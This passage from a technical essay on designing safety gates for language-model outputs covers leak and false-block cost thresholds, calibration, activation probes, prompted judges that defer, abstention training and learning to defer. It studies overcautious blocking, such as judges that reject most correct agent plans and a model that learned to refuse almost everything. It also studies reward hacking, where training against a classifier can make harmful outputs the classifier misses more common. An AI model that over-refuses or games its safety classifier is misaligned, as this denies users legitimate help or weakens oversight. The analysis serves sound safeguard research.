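Harm can also grow faster than the number of leaks. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model in which an attacker needs help with every step of a long process. Suppose there are ten steps, and the attacker gets one independent try at each. If each try succeeds 60% of the time, the attacker completes the process about 0.6% of the time. If a better gate halves the success rate to 30%, the chance of completing the process falls by a factor of about 1,000. A fixed L per leak would count this improvement as only halving the harm. The factor of 1,000 depends on the attacker getting only one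 try per step.

### Costs that differ between users

F depends on what the user gets instead of the blocked output. Anthropic argued at the launch of Claude Fable 5 that an answer from its next-best model was "a far better experience than an outright refusal". If such a fallback lowers F from 1 to 0.1 and L stays at 1,000, the blocking threshold falls from about 0.001 to about 0.0001, which justifies blocking more outputs. But Constantin reported that some users' sessions stopped mid-task after harmless requests triggered the safeguards, which is a larger loss than one weaker answer.

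Hiding a safeguard can raise F, the cost of a false block, because a user who does not know that the safeguard has intervened has no reason to rephrase the request or try another tool. Anthropic at first hid the safeguards that restricted Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models. It later told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible, and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff".

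Some users also lose much more than others from the same block. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, and gives selected life-science institutions a less restricted service. Anthropic offers verified security professionals three tiers of access, as of October 2026. If a false block harms a verified chemist ten times as much as an ordinary user, and verified chemists elicit harmful outputs a tenth as often, the likelihood ratio needed to justify blocking them is about a hundred times higher. This assumes that verification works, since an attacker who stole a verified account would also get the looser threshold.

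When everyone faces the same threshold, false blocks fall mainly on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. In Sharma and colleagues' 2025 system, the false-positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model itself refused 3.6% of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. Across all production traffic, the classifiers had raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points.

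An average can hide this almost completely. If one acceptable output in 1,000 answers a specialist's question and the gate blocks 26% of those, the blocks add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall false-block rate. The gate could stay within a 0.1% budget while withholding a quarter of specialist answers. A designer can prevent this with a separate cap for specialist questions or a higher F for them, but either option requires a way to recognise such questions. Better classifiers also help. Sharma and colleagues found that, at a fixed level of robustness, larger classifiers generally made fewer false blocks on both sets of chemistry questions.

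### When the base rate is unknown

A new product has no traffic from which to estimate π. One response is to choose the gate with the lowest cost at the worst possible base rate, which statisticians call a *minimax* rule. For a fixed gate, the expected cost changes in a straight line with the base rate, as *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) notes. The worst case is therefore at one end. It is L × leak rate if every output is harmful, and F × false-block rate if none is. Lowering the threshold reduces the first quantity and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when

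L × leak rate = F × false-block rate

This is the *equalizer rule* in *Design of Data-Driven Mathematical Laws for Optimal Statistical Classification Systems* (2016). It is far too cautious for most output gates because it protects against the case where every output is harmful, which no chemistry assistant will face. With L = 1,000 and F = 1, the false-block rate has to be 1,000 times the leak rate, so a gate that leaked 0.05% of harmful outputs would block half of the acceptable ones.

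It makes more sense to consider only plausible base rates. The next table gives the chemistry assistant's approximate daily costs at three of them, again with L = 1,000 and F = 1.

| Base rate | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 101,000 | 55,000 |

Both gates cost the most at the highest base rate, and the lower threshold costs less there, so it is the minimax choice. If only one in 100,000 outputs is harmful, the lower threshold costs 3,500 a day more than the original. If one in 1,000 is harmful, the original costs 46,000 a day more than the lower one. The two cost the same at about one in 12,500, so the designer only has to judge whether the base rate is above or below that.

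Kramár and colleagues used a similar-looking rule early in their project, when they searched for better probes with AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs. The search minimised the largest of several weighted error rates, with a weight of 200 on false alarms for ordinary prompts and 4 on missed attacks. In a true minimax rule, those weights would be the costs of single errors, so a false alarm would be 50 times as bad as a missed attack. More plausibly, the weights already reflected the rarity of attacks, in which case the rule does not protect against a wrong guess about the base rate.

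Unknown costs are harder to handle than an unknown base rate. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* warns that methods for an unknown base rate do not carry over directly to unknown costs. One difficulty is that the base rate π can't exceed 1, whereas the cost of a leak, L, has no obvious upper limit, so a designer who guards against every possible L will block everything.

### Getting numbers from people and accounts

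Some industries already record what errors cost. *ConfGuard* (2026) calculates the cost of a gate on the decisions of language-model agents that plan machine maintenance, where a failure costs $50,000. With no attack under way, the gated system costs $6.90 per decision, $3.60 for escalated cases and the rest for maintenance ordered on false alarms. Under one attack, the gated system costs $55 per decision and the undefended one $1,065. Under another, the undefended agent is useless but appears to cost nothing, because it never acts on the failure forecast and the cost model leaves out its inspections.

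Most designers have to ask people to estimate the cost of a leak (L) and the cost of a false block (F). *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) scales the two costs so that they add up to one, which makes the threshold F/(L + F) equal to F. A designer can therefore ask an expert how likely an output must be to cause harm before the gate should block it. An answer of c implies that L/F is (1 − c)/c, so "one in 1,000" gives 999. But few people have a firm sense of the difference between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, and the second answer makes L/F about ten times as large.

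Questions about counts are easier to answer. To choose between the chemistry assistant's two thresholds, the designer only needs to decide whether preventing one leak is worth withholding 800 acceptable answers. A designer who thinks L/F is somewhere between 2,000 and 200,000 can say yes without choosing an exact value.

Splitting L into parts also helps, because different experts know about different parts. L is the extra chance of harm caused by the leak, multiplied by the size of the harm. For illustration, if an attack would do $10 billion of damage and one leaked answer raises its chance by one in ten million, L is $1,000. L would be much lower if the same answer were in every textbook, because releasing it would add almost nothing to the risk. F also has several parts, so a designer who counts only the lost answer will set it too low. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of safeguards for Taiwanese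 users, reports from deployment that false positives degraded the user experience and raised maintenance costs.

### Pricing a catastrophe

Many people object to putting a number on the worst harms at all. The objection is partly moral. On this view, no number of inconvenienced chemists is as bad as a mass poisoning, so the two can't be compared with a ratio like L/F. The objection is also about evidence. Nobody has data on how often a leaked answer leads to a chemical attack, and an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 gives a threshold that could be wrong by nearly as much. The problem also arises for harms short of catastrophe. Li and colleagues raised it for missed cancers, and *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) adds that even the anxiety and pain caused by medical errors are hard to quantify precisely.

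The usual reply is that every threshold already weighs leaks against false blocks. If a leak were infinitely bad, the gate could not release any output with a harm probability above zero, and the developer would have to withdraw the product. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, citing potential catastrophe, but it also weighed the alternative of delaying the model for everyone by weeks or months. Its later update narrowed what it calls the safety margin, the band of very probably harmless content that the gate still blocks. Both decisions traded some risk of misuse against the value of access.

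Leaving L unstated can also lead to more false blocks than necessary for the same number of leaks. Suppose a company runs two gates against the same kind of harm. Tightening the first enough to prevent one more leak would add 200 false blocks, while loosening the second enough to allow one more leak would remove 2,000. Making both changes would keep total leaks the same and avoid 1,800 false blocks. This holds for any L, so even someone who refuses to put a number on the harm has reason to compare how many false blocks each gate adds per leak prevented.

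The reply is right about consistency, but it doesn't show that the implied ratio is the designer's own judgment. In the refusal budget example, the ratio changes tenfold when the base rate changes tenfold, even if nobody has changed their mind about how bad a leak is. A designer who adopts a leak cap because a regulator requires it also reveals very little about their own values.

Hard caps are also easier for outsiders to check. Someone with labelled examples can test whether a gate leaks less than 5% of harmful outputs, but not whether a company sincerely considers one leak as bad as 1,000 false blocks. A company under commercial pressure could lower its private estimate of L without anyone noticing, but outsiders would see it loosen a published cap. Outside checks matter most when the people a leak would hurt are not customers and have no say in the threshold.

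Caps have practical weaknesses, however. Kramár and colleagues sometimes used a metric with hard cutoffs for false-positive rates, but found it too confusing because a tiny change in a probe could turn a pass into a failure. A cap on the leak rate also doesn't limit the number of leaks, which matters more than the rate when the harm is catastrophic. If harmful outputs from the chemistry assistant rise from 100 to 1,000 a day, a 5% cap allows 50 leaks instead of 5. The gate would need a leak rate of 0.5% to keep the number at 5.

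A designer who sets a cap on leaks can still calculate how many false blocks it would take to prevent each further leak. If meeting the cap would take 100,000, the gate probably cannot distinguish harmful from acceptable outputs well enough in that subject. The designer might then look for a better score, limit the subject to verified users, or keep the cap and accept the false blocks.

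## Estimating whether an output is harmful or wrong

The cost formulas take the harm probability, p, as given, but a gate has to work from a score. The score only needs to rank outputs correctly if the designer tunes the threshold on labelled outputs, but it must also be calibrated if the designer calculates the threshold from stated costs.

### Ranking is enough to tune a cutoff

Franc and colleagues define a *proper uncertainty score* as one that always gives a lower value to a case with a lower conditional risk. With r for the conditional risk and s for the score,

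r(x) < r(x′) implies s(x) < s(x′)

Doubling every score changes nothing because the order stays the same, but ties can cause problems. If a judge model gives 3 out of 10 both to outputs with a conditional risk of 0.001 and to outputs with a conditional risk of 0.1, no cutoff can separate them. One way to learn a proper score is to train a separate model to predict the loss on each case, since the best possible prediction is the conditional risk.

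A *risk–coverage curve* shows the trade-off between coverage and selective risk for a given score. The designer sorts labelled cases from the lowest score to the highest and, after each case, plots the share of cases included so far (coverage) against their average loss (selective risk). If four answers in order of rising uncertainty are right, right, wrong and right, the selective risk after each answer is 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4.

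The fall from 1/3 to 1/4 means that deciding an extra, supposedly riskier case made the decisions more reliable on average. With four cases this is probably chance, but in a large sample it would mean that the score ranks some cases in the wrong order. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, calls a band of confidence scores an *inversion zone* if decisions in the band are more accurate than the average decision above it. Doku proved that raising the cutoff can lower accuracy if and only if there is an inversion zone, and recommends checking for these zones on held-out data. Doku's experiments used recommender systems and clinical triage, not language models.

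### Stated costs need calibrated probabilities

The thresholds D/L and 1 − D/F are probabilities, so a gate that compares them with an uncalibrated score can behave very differently from the one intended. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested this with a gate on factual answers. Qwen3-14B answered 2,000 trivia questions and then judged whether each of its answers was true. The score was the probability it gave to "True" rather than "False". The gate released an answer if the score exceeded a threshold of 0.65 or, in a separate run, 0.85.

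They calibrated the score by fitting a two-parameter curve to 500 other labelled answers. They also trained a selector, a separate version of the model, on 8,000 labelled answers to predict which answers were correct. The table averages the share of answers released over the two confidence levels and pools the errors.

| Score | Chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one | Answers released | Released answers that were wrong |
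|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 0.779 | 71.0% | 35.7% |
| Calibrated | 0.779 | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Trained selector, calibrated | 0.852 | 30.9% | 14.5% |

After calibration, the gate released over two thirds fewer answers, because the uncalibrated score had been far too confident. Calibration did not change the ranking of answers, so it could not make the score more informative. Improving the ranking required new information from labelled answers. At a required confidence of 0.85, the calibrated gate released two of 2,000 answers (0.1%), while the selector released 20.9%.

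Even a calibrated score needs correcting if half of the test set was harmful and real traffic is mostly harmless. A score of s then corresponds to live odds of

p/(1 − p) = s/(1 − s) × π/(1 − π)

At a base rate of one in 10,000, a score of 0.99 means a harm probability of about 1%. The earlier thresholds of 0.0005 and 0.5 correspond to test-set scores of about 0.83 and 0.9999. The correction assumes that the harmful outputs in the test set resemble those in real traffic, and that the acceptable outputs do too.

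### Checking calibration when harm is rare

Suppose the designer wants to confirm that outputs with a stated harm probability of 0.0005 are harmful one time in 2,000. If they are, a sample of 2,000 has a 37% chance of containing no harmful outputs. If the true rate were three times as high, that chance would still be 5%. Measuring the rate to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 100 harmful examples, which means labelling about 200,000 outputs.

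The labels also have to be extremely accurate. If labellers wrongly mark one acceptable output in 1,000 as harmful, the measured rate will be about 0.0015 when the true rate is 0.0005. The designer will then conclude that a perfectly calibrated score was too low by a factor of three.

Summary measures are little help when harm is rare. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability of harm and the outcome, which is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 otherwise. If one in 10,000 outputs is harmful, a useless estimator that gives every output a zero probability of harm has a Brier score of 0.0001, which looks nearly perfect.

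Designers can save effort by labelling a larger share of the high-scoring outputs and reweighting the results to match traffic. This works well near the upper threshold, where harmful examples are common, but much less well near the lower one. The chemistry assistant's original gate releases about 10 harmful outputs a day among 999,000, so a reviewer would need to read about 300,000 released outputs for a 95% chance of finding even one harmful output.

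Developers can avoid the problem by setting thresholds based on observed rates, as with a refusal budget, without stating any output's probability of harm. However, they then cannot calculate the cutoffs directly from L, F and D.

### Where harm scores come from

| Source | Input | Output | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | The model's internal activations | A score at each token | Flags harmless technical requests; needs retraining for each model |
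| Fine-tuned classifier | The response, often with its prompt | A score for the text so far | Misses disguised content; shares errors with similar classifiers |
| Prompted judge | The text and written instructions | A verdict or a stated probability | Gives coarse scores; rejects too much when evidence is missing |

A *linear probe*, the simplest activation probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

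Researchers compared a probe with two fine-tuned classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The cutoffs were set so that each method refused 0.1% of the WildChat dataset. The probe stopped more attacks than the smaller classifier and almost as many as the larger one, a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. When the probe used activations from every layer of the model, it missed about 1.4% of attacks, and it did worse with fewer layers. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers.

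Fine-tuned classifiers take text as input, so a developer can use the same classifier with several models. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on synthetic conversations written to illustrate a set of rules. The two classifiers' rankings of the attacks were more similar to each other than to the probe's, which suggests that a probe and a classifier make less similar mistakes than two classifiers do. "Deferring to a stronger model" covers how to combine a probe with a classifier.

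A prompted judge is a general language model with written instructions and no special training. A developer can change its policy by editing the prompt. However, it tends to be the most expensive source of estimates to run, and small changes in its input can change its verdicts substantially.

### Scores that update while text streams

A gate that shows text as the model writes it has to act before the response is complete, but the training labels usually describe whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges share an opening and only one of them later turns harmful. Standard training pushes the score for the opening towards 0.5, even though the opening itself is harmless.

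Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe to avoid this by giving more weight to tokens that already looked harmful. Each token's weight is proportional to exp(z), where z is its score in log-odds, so a token with a score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. Training therefore barely penalizes the probe for giving the shared opening a low score. It heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange, which suits a gate where one alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

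They also averaged the score over 16 tokens in training, so that one odd token could not trigger the gate, and used a running average in deployment. Either change alone let fewer attacks through, and the two together worked best.

A gate that checks a response as it streams has many chances to block it wrongly. If each token in a harmless 1,000-token response had an independent one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, the gate would cut off about 1% of such responses. Scores at neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the designer should set the threshold using the highest score in each complete response. Leaks are also harder to define, because the user may have read something harmful before the gate acts. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, and they note that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

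### A judge that could defer

One way to get three actions from a prompted judge is to offer it three verdicts. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) tried this in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, on actions that AI agents had planned but not yet carried out. In a retail task, these included refunds and changes to orders. They paired correct plans with copies whose last action was wrong, such as cancelling another customer's order, and showed the judge between one and eight actions at a time.

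When Llama-3.3-70B judged retail plans and could only accept or reject them, it caught 76.5% of wrong single-action plans and rejected 41.9% of correct ones. For eight-action plans, it caught 97.0% of wrong ones but rejected 93.5% of correct ones. Many of these false rejections occurred because the agent had not yet run the earlier actions, so the judge did not have their results. When given those results, the judge rejected 29.0% of correct eight-action plans and caught 78.0% of wrong ones.

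They then added "defer" for steps that the judge could neither approve nor fault on the available evidence. The last two columns cover only the plans that the judge decided.

| Task and actions shown | Correct plans deferred | Wrong plans deferred | Correct plans rejected | Wrong plans caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, 1 | 0% | 0% | 16.1% | 74.0% |
| Retail, 2 | 6.5% | 19.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% |
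| Retail, 8 | 61.3% | 38.0% | 75.0% | 92.7% |
| AppWorld, 1 | 0% | 0.5% | 28.5% | 78.3% |
| AppWorld, 2 | 25.5% | 27.4% | 43.6% | 85.5% |
| AppWorld, 8 | 29.0% | 22.6% | 48.6% | 97.3% |

In the retail task, the judge deferred on 19 of the 31 correct eight-action plans and cited missing observations for 18 of them. Those deferrals were sensible, but the judge still rejected nine of the other 12 plans. On AppWorld, where agents work across several apps, the option to defer changed little. The judge deferred about as often with eight actions as with two, and it still rejected nearly half of the correct plans it decided. The new prompt also changed the judge's other verdicts, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from the two-verdict test.

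A judge's "defer" is therefore a poor substitute for a deferral band. The judge had no figure for the cost of a review, and nothing limited its deferrals to cases where review had the lowest expected cost. A numerical score lets the designer choose the thresholds, but it has to rank cases well. When Han and colleagues asked for error probabilities from 0 to 100, every judge ranked retail plans less accurately when the plans had eight actions than when they had two, and changing the threshold can't correct a poor ranking. Supplying the missing results is more promising where the gate can get them.

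### A scoring rule for wrong answers

When a gate screens for wrong answers, p is the probability that the answer is wrong. The answering model can help by abstaining when it is unsure, but only if its training and tests make that worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated level, t. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). If the chance of being right is q, the expected score from answering is

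q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when q > t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at t = 0.9. This rule matches the earlier one for a gate without a reviewer if L = t/(1 − t) and F = 1. The blocking threshold F/(L + F) is then 1 − t, so the gate blocks an answer when its chance of being right is below t.

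Most tests in effect set t to zero. Wrong answers and abstentions both score nothing, so any guess that might be right is worth making. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. They argue that such tests reward bluffing, and that adding a few specialised honesty tests will not change this unless the main leaderboards change too. They want the mainstream tests to include t in their instructions. One model could then do best at every level of t, whereas with an unstated penalty the best amount of guessing depends on a number the model isn't given.

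A model also applies a confidence threshold when nobody states one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B answered when its confidence was above about 39% and abstained otherwise. That threshold is optimal under the scoring rule if a wrong answer loses about 0.6 points. A medical or legal service would presumably want a much larger penalty.

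### How often models guess

*AbstentionBench* tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram and the dog's weight isn't stated. Other questions rest on false premises or have no known answer. Models correctly abstained on nearly all the questions in one dataset and almost none in another. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well on average.

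Training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. They often invented the missing information and gave a definite answer, even when their written reasoning had expressed doubt. Letting them reason for longer generally made them abstain even less, while a carefully written system prompt made them abstain more. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can represent internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain. A gate that reads activations or reasoning might therefore catch some errors that can't be detected from the final answer alone.

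The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2025 or earlier, and current models differ widely in how often they guess when they do not know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, measures this as the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

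The number of wrong answers that reach the gate also depends on how often the model is right. With a guessing rate of 50%, a model that is right on 80% of questions gives wrong answers to 10%, while one that is right on 40% gives wrong answers to 30%. A model can also have a low guessing rate because it is too cautious, since the measure does not count questions that it declined but would have got right.

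Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this 3,000-question test a weight of 10% in the firm's overall index and avoiding guesses a weight of 5%. These weights imply a value of t. For a model that is right on half the questions and wrong on a quarter, one more guess raises the index only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of being right.

### Training models to abstain

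Some methods train a model to abstain using labelled examples. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes R-Tuning, which checks whether a model answers each training question correctly and then trains it to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" accordingly. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) replaces the correctness labels with the model's own confidence, measured by the average log-probability of the words in its answer, and trains the model to say "I'm not sure" on questions where its answer scored low. A right answer outscored a wrong one 73% to 86% of the time.

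Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for right answers, penalises it for wrong ones, and gives abstention a reward in between. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

A badly chosen penalty for wrong answers can produce a model that answers everything or nothing. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems. The model was right about 70% of the time, so always answering would break even at a penalty of about 2.3 points. At a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of problems. At four times that penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training, even though the scoring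 rule would have favoured answering those. Training changed the model's general tendency to answer but taught it very little about which questions to answer.

A fixed penalty also sets a fixed threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that the TruthRL method uses a penalty of 1, which corresponds to t = 0.5, and that the Reinforced Hesitation method trains a separate model for each penalty. A designer who later needs a different threshold would need another model.

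Varying the penalty during training does not necessarily solve this. Terven and colleagues tried it with Qwen3-14B, using a method that compares several sampled responses to the same question. If the model answers in every sample, a higher required confidence lowers all the rewards by the same amount. The comparison cancels this change, so the model learns nothing from it. Their reinforcement learning results varied between runs and did not establish a consistent gain.

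The separate selector gave a clearer improvement and took less time to train, 1.9 hours for three runs compared with 23.7 hours for twelve runs of reinforcement learning. It also lets a designer change the threshold without retraining. But when the researchers applied it to a second set of questions without recalibrating it, 43.0% of the released answers were wrong, and the gate scored worse than one that released nothing.

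### Training the generator to avoid the threshold

A developer can also train the model to produce outputs that are easier to score, instead of improving the score itself. Ball and Haupt propose a method for this called *Boundary Guidance*, which steers outputs away from the gate's cutoff. Suppose releasing an output becomes less valuable as the score rises, and blocking it becomes more valuable. If the cutoff is where the two values are equal, the system does worst on outputs exactly at the cutoff. The earlier cost formulas gave the same result.

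Ball and Haupt used reinforcement learning with the reward

u + |s − 0.5|

Here u is a helpfulness score from a separate model, and s is the harm score from Llama Guard 2, a fine-tuned safety classifier. Four models were trained on 7,880 prompts, a mixture of jailbreaks, harmful questions and ordinary requests. GPT-4.1 then rated what users would see after the gate acted.

| Model | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
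|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | 2.13 | 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | 2.72 | 2.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | 2.63 | 2.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | 2.77 | 2.71 |

The small drop in helpfulness for the largest model was not statistically significant. Each result comes from a single training run, so it is unclear how much the gains would vary between runs.

The gains depend on the rest of the reward and on the classifier. Without the helpfulness term, the smallest model learned to refuse nearly everything, which is an easy way to stay far from the cutoff. When Ball and Haupt dropped that term and used a weaker classifier, ShieldGemma-2B, the 7-billion-parameter model's helpfulness also fell, from 2.99 to 2.10.

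Another variant rewarded the model for giving clearly unsafe answers to unsafe prompts, on the theory that the gate would catch them more easily. Harmfulness rose in three of the four models, because the answers became more explicit and the gate still missed some.

The deeper risk comes from basing the reward on the classifier's score and not on actual harm. A harmful output that the classifier confidently scores as safe earns the full reward for distance from the cutoff, so training can make such outputs more common. Ball and Haupt acknowledge this possibility. Their average results show no sign of it, but they did not test a deployed gate that uses a different classifier from the one in training.

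Training against the gate can also make its scores less well calibrated. If the model learns to produce more of the harmful outputs that the classifier misses, a score that used to mean a harm probability of one in 10,000 might come to mean one in 1,000. The developer therefore needs new labels for the retrained model's outputs before reusing the old thresholds, and those labels should not come from the classifier that supplied the reward.

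The reward should also use the same cutoff as the gate. With L = 1,000 and F = 1, a calibrated gate without a reviewer blocks outputs with p above about 0.001. A reward based on distance from a cutoff of 0.5 would give an output with p = 0.01 a score of 0.49 out of a possible 0.5, even though the gate would block it.

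## Learning when to defer

The thresholds so far assumed that the reviewer never errs. Suppose instead that the reviewer misses a share m of harmful outputs and wrongly blocks a share w of acceptable ones. With L for the cost of a leak, F for a false block and D for a review, deferring an output with harm probability p has an expected cost of

D + pmL + (1 − p)wF

### Thresholds with a fallible reviewer

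Releasing still costs pL and blocking still costs (1 − p)F. Comparing each with the cost of deferring and solving for p gives the new thresholds. The gate should release when

p < (D + wF) / [(1 − m)L + wF]

and block when

p > [(1 − w)F − D] / [(1 − w)F + mL]

If m and w are zero, these thresholds reduce to the earlier ones, D/L and 1 − D/F. With L = 1,000, F = 1 and D = 0.5, the deferral band then runs from 0.0005 to 0.5. If the reviewer instead misses 5% of harmful outputs and wrongly blocks 2% of acceptable ones, the band shrinks to about 0.00055 to 0.0094.

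Misses cause almost all of this change. The upper threshold would be 0.49 if the reviewer made only false blocks and 0.0098 if they made only misses. When a leak carries a loss of 1,000, a 5% chance of missing a harmful output adds an expected loss of 50, while the loss from blocking an output is never more than 1. About one of the ten outputs at p = 0.1 in the earlier example is harmful. Blocking all ten gives an expected loss of 9. Deferring them adds 5 for the reviews and about 50 for the chance that the reviewer misses the harmful one. Review would be worthwhile here only if the reviewer missed fewer than about 0.4% of harmful outputs.

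Blocking such outputs has a lower expected loss than sending them to the reviewer, even though the reviewer judges 97.7% of them correctly and blocking them all is correct only 10% of the time. Comparing accuracies would therefore lead to the wrong choice. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) proved in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that deferring a set of cases raises accuracy exactly when the reviewer is more accurate on that set than the model, but this is the right test only when all errors are equally harmful.

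The next table reprices the chemistry assistant's gates at D = 0.5.

| Gate | Daily cost, perfect reviewer | Daily cost, fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Block above the original threshold | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Block above the lower threshold | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Defer between the two, block above the original | about 8,000 | about 8,300 |
| Defer everything above the lower threshold | about 7,500 | about 12,400 |

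The last gate goes from having the lowest loss to having the highest. It sends the reviewer 95 harmful outputs a day, and the reviewer lets nearly five of them through.

A deferral band exists at all only if

D < (1 − m − w) × LF/(L + F)

If m + w = 1, the reviewer blocks harmful and acceptable outputs equally often, and a review is worthless at any price.

The designer can influence m and w by telling the reviewer how strict to be. Suppose a stricter standard cuts misses to 0.2% but raises false blocks to 20%. The upper threshold then rises from 0.0094 to about 0.11, because a reviewer who misses less can safely be given riskier outputs.

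### The general rule

These thresholds are a special case of a simple rule, which is to defer when the expected saving exceeds the cost of deferring. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved it for free reviews and equally bad errors. The best system then defers whenever the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, added a fixed cost for consulting a second model. Deferring is best when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than that cost. For a gate, the condition is

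min[pL, (1 − p)F] − [pmL + (1 − p)wF] > D

Here m and w can vary between outputs. They are the reviewer's error rates on outputs that look the same to the gate, even if the reviewer has extra information, such as proof of where the user works. A wrong choice between deferring and deciding increases the loss by the difference between the two sides, so mistakes near the boundary add little loss.

### When the gate's own score is enough

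Many systems defer whenever the first model's confidence is low and ignore how well the second would do. Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that this works as well as the best rule if ranking cases by the first model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second model. This happens, for example, when the second model is equally reliable on every case. Similarly, if m and w are the same for all outputs, a gate needs only p and the two thresholds above.

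This condition can fail when the reviewer is a specialist. Suppose a chemist reviews a synthesis route and a piece of code, both with p = 0.005. Blocking either one has an expected loss of 0.995. The chemist has the error rates used so far on the route, so deferring it has an expected loss of about 0.77. On code, the chemist misses 40% of harmful outputs and wrongly blocks 10% of acceptable ones, which raises the expected loss from deferring to about 2.6. The gate should therefore defer the route and block the code, but no threshold on p can do this because p is the same for both.

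Jitkrittum and colleagues produced the same problem with image classifiers. Their second model trained on every dog picture in ImageNet but only a small fraction of the other pictures. A confidence rule sent it non-dog pictures, which it classified badly. When the second model had trained on all the pictures, knowing its confidence helped little.

The confidence rule also fails when labels are noisy. In a second experiment, the training images in some classes had random labels. Both models were then unreliable on those classes, and the rule wasted deferrals on them. A gate has the same problem when its policy is so vague that reviewers disagree about what it forbids. The gate's score will be near the middle of its range, but the reviewer's verdict will be little better than chance, so a clearer policy would help more than a review.

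The remedy in these experiments was a small network trained to predict, from the first model's output alone, whether the second model would do better. This improved on the confidence rule in both settings without running the second model on every case. However, when the second model's errors were harder to predict, one version of the network overfitted badly, even though its hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units. If nothing the gate observes predicts the reviewer's errors, a learned rule can do no better than a threshold on the gate's own score.

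### Training a rule to defer

To train a gate to defer when a reviewer would help, a developer needs examples that each include an output, its true label and the reviewer's verdict. The labels must come from a source other than the reviewer. Otherwise the reviewer would appear never to err, and the trained gate would defer too often.

Training a gate to defer means minimising the *deferral loss*, which is 0 for a correct decision by the gate, 1 for a wrong one, and c for a deferral, where c might be 1 if the reviewer errs and 0 otherwise. Neural networks learn by small adjustments that reduce a loss, but the deferral loss stays the same as the network's scores change slightly, until the chosen action changes and the loss jumps. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) note in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* that minimising the deferral loss directly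 is generally intractable for complex models. Developers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a *surrogate loss*.

Mozannar and Sontag built theirs by adding "defer" to the list of classes. For a gate, the network produces scores for "acceptable", "harmful" and "defer", which a softmax converts into positive shares, q, that add up to one. The loss on an example is

−log q(true label) − R × log q(defer)

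where R is 1 if the reviewer was right and 0 if not. When the reviewer was wrong, this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for a classifier. When the reviewer was right, training raises both the true label's share and that of "defer".

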